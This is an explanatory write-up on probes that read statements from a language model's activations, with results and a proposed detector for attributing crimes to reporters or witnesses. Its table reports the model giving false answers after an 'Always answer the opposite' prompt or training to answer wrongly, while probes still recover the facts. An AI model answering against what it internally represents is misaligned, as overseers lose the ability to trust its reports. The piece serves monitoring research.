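A score can indicate that an answer is wrong without identifying the right one. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to extract whole statements, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), from Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text described where two people live, what they do for work and what they like to eat, six facts in all.

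One set of probes checks the activation at each token for a name, country, job or food. A separate measure compares each country, job or food with the names and pairs it with the closest match. This measure builds on binding IDs, the tags that link a name to its attribute. It uses only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in an activation. To find these dimensions, the researchers changed the activations at a name and a country together and measured which combinations of changes made the model pair them.

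They trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact. The table shows how often each method got all six facts right, with the average overlap between its statements and the true ones in brackets:

| Text | Asking the model | Reading its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% (1.00) | 97% (0.99) |
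| Stories | 93% (0.98) | 55% (0.90) |
| Spanish stories | 40% (0.78) | 26% (0.78) |
| Stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 4% (0.48) | 55% (0.90) |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer them wrongly | 0% (0.00) | 9% (0.68) |

The overlap is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements across the two lists. If a probe gets five facts right and one wrong, the lists contain seven distinct statements, so the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

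Asking the model worked better than using the probes on ordinary text, but the probes did much better when something had made the model's answers unreliable. Stereotypes about which jobs men and women do also affected the probes less than the model's answers. The probes are therefore promising for role confusion, if the activations contain the right role when the model gives the wrong one.

However, the current method could not detect the error because it infers the relation from the type of attribute. It treats every country as where someone lives and every job as what someone does. For "fraud", the probes cannot distinguish a person who committed the crime from one who reported on it. They also assign every attribute to somebody. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on reading statements from models, describes the method as far from open-ended. The lists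 of possible values included only 14 jobs and 16 countries.

Texts with more people are also difficult. In an example with three people, the measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. But it did match indirect references, "the former" and "the latter", to the right person in either order. This is encouraging for errors like the one about James Keene, where Google's system may have misread "he", although the tests of indirect references used template sentences about two people.

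### Building a detector for role confusion

Researchers would need to train a probe on texts that name the person who committed a crime and someone who reported on it or witnessed it. Each pair of a person and a crime would need a label, such as "convicted", "accused", "reported on" or "gave evidence". Every text should have a version with the roles swapped, so that the probe can't succeed by learning that certain names belong to innocent people.

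The experiments on roles suggested that the detector should read the whole residual stream, not just the workspace. They also suggested that the test should use people who weren't in the training examples, because the role probes did poorly on them. Some error probes do work on new material. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, a 2026 study of corrupted values in problems, probes had an AUROC above 0.91 on types of error absent from their training.

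The detector would need to be tested on natural text. *Legible Failures* used one-word answers and lists of pairs, while a real article has full names, pronouns, quotations and several people in the same case. The Wikipedia article about Keene would make a good test, because the detector would have to link the life sentence in Butner to Larry Hall.

Outside researchers, who can't see the activations of Copilot or AI Overviews, could give the same article to an open model and probe that instead. This might catch the false statement but wouldn't explain how the commercial system produced it.

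A detector would probably work better for errors in reading the prompt than for errors of memory, because when the prompt doesn't state a person's role, a probe can find it only if the model learned it in training. The probes that Cheang and colleagues tested were also poor at telling strongly associated false answers from true ones.

Any new detector should outperform simpler methods on the same articles. These include predictive entropy, the deletion test for ignored role words, and asking a model, "According to this article, who was convicted?"

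False alarms could be the biggest practical problem. In an invented example, 100 of 100,000 answers about reporters contain a false accusation, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the other answers. That produces 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the detector's warnings are correct. The AUROC alone doesn't show this, so researchers would also need to report how many correct answers the detector flags at the threshold a company would use.

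Automatic steering would be risky with so many false alarms. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to send doubtful cases to a person for review. A search company could also leave out the flagged sentence and show the link to the article, which would do much less harm when the warning was wrong.
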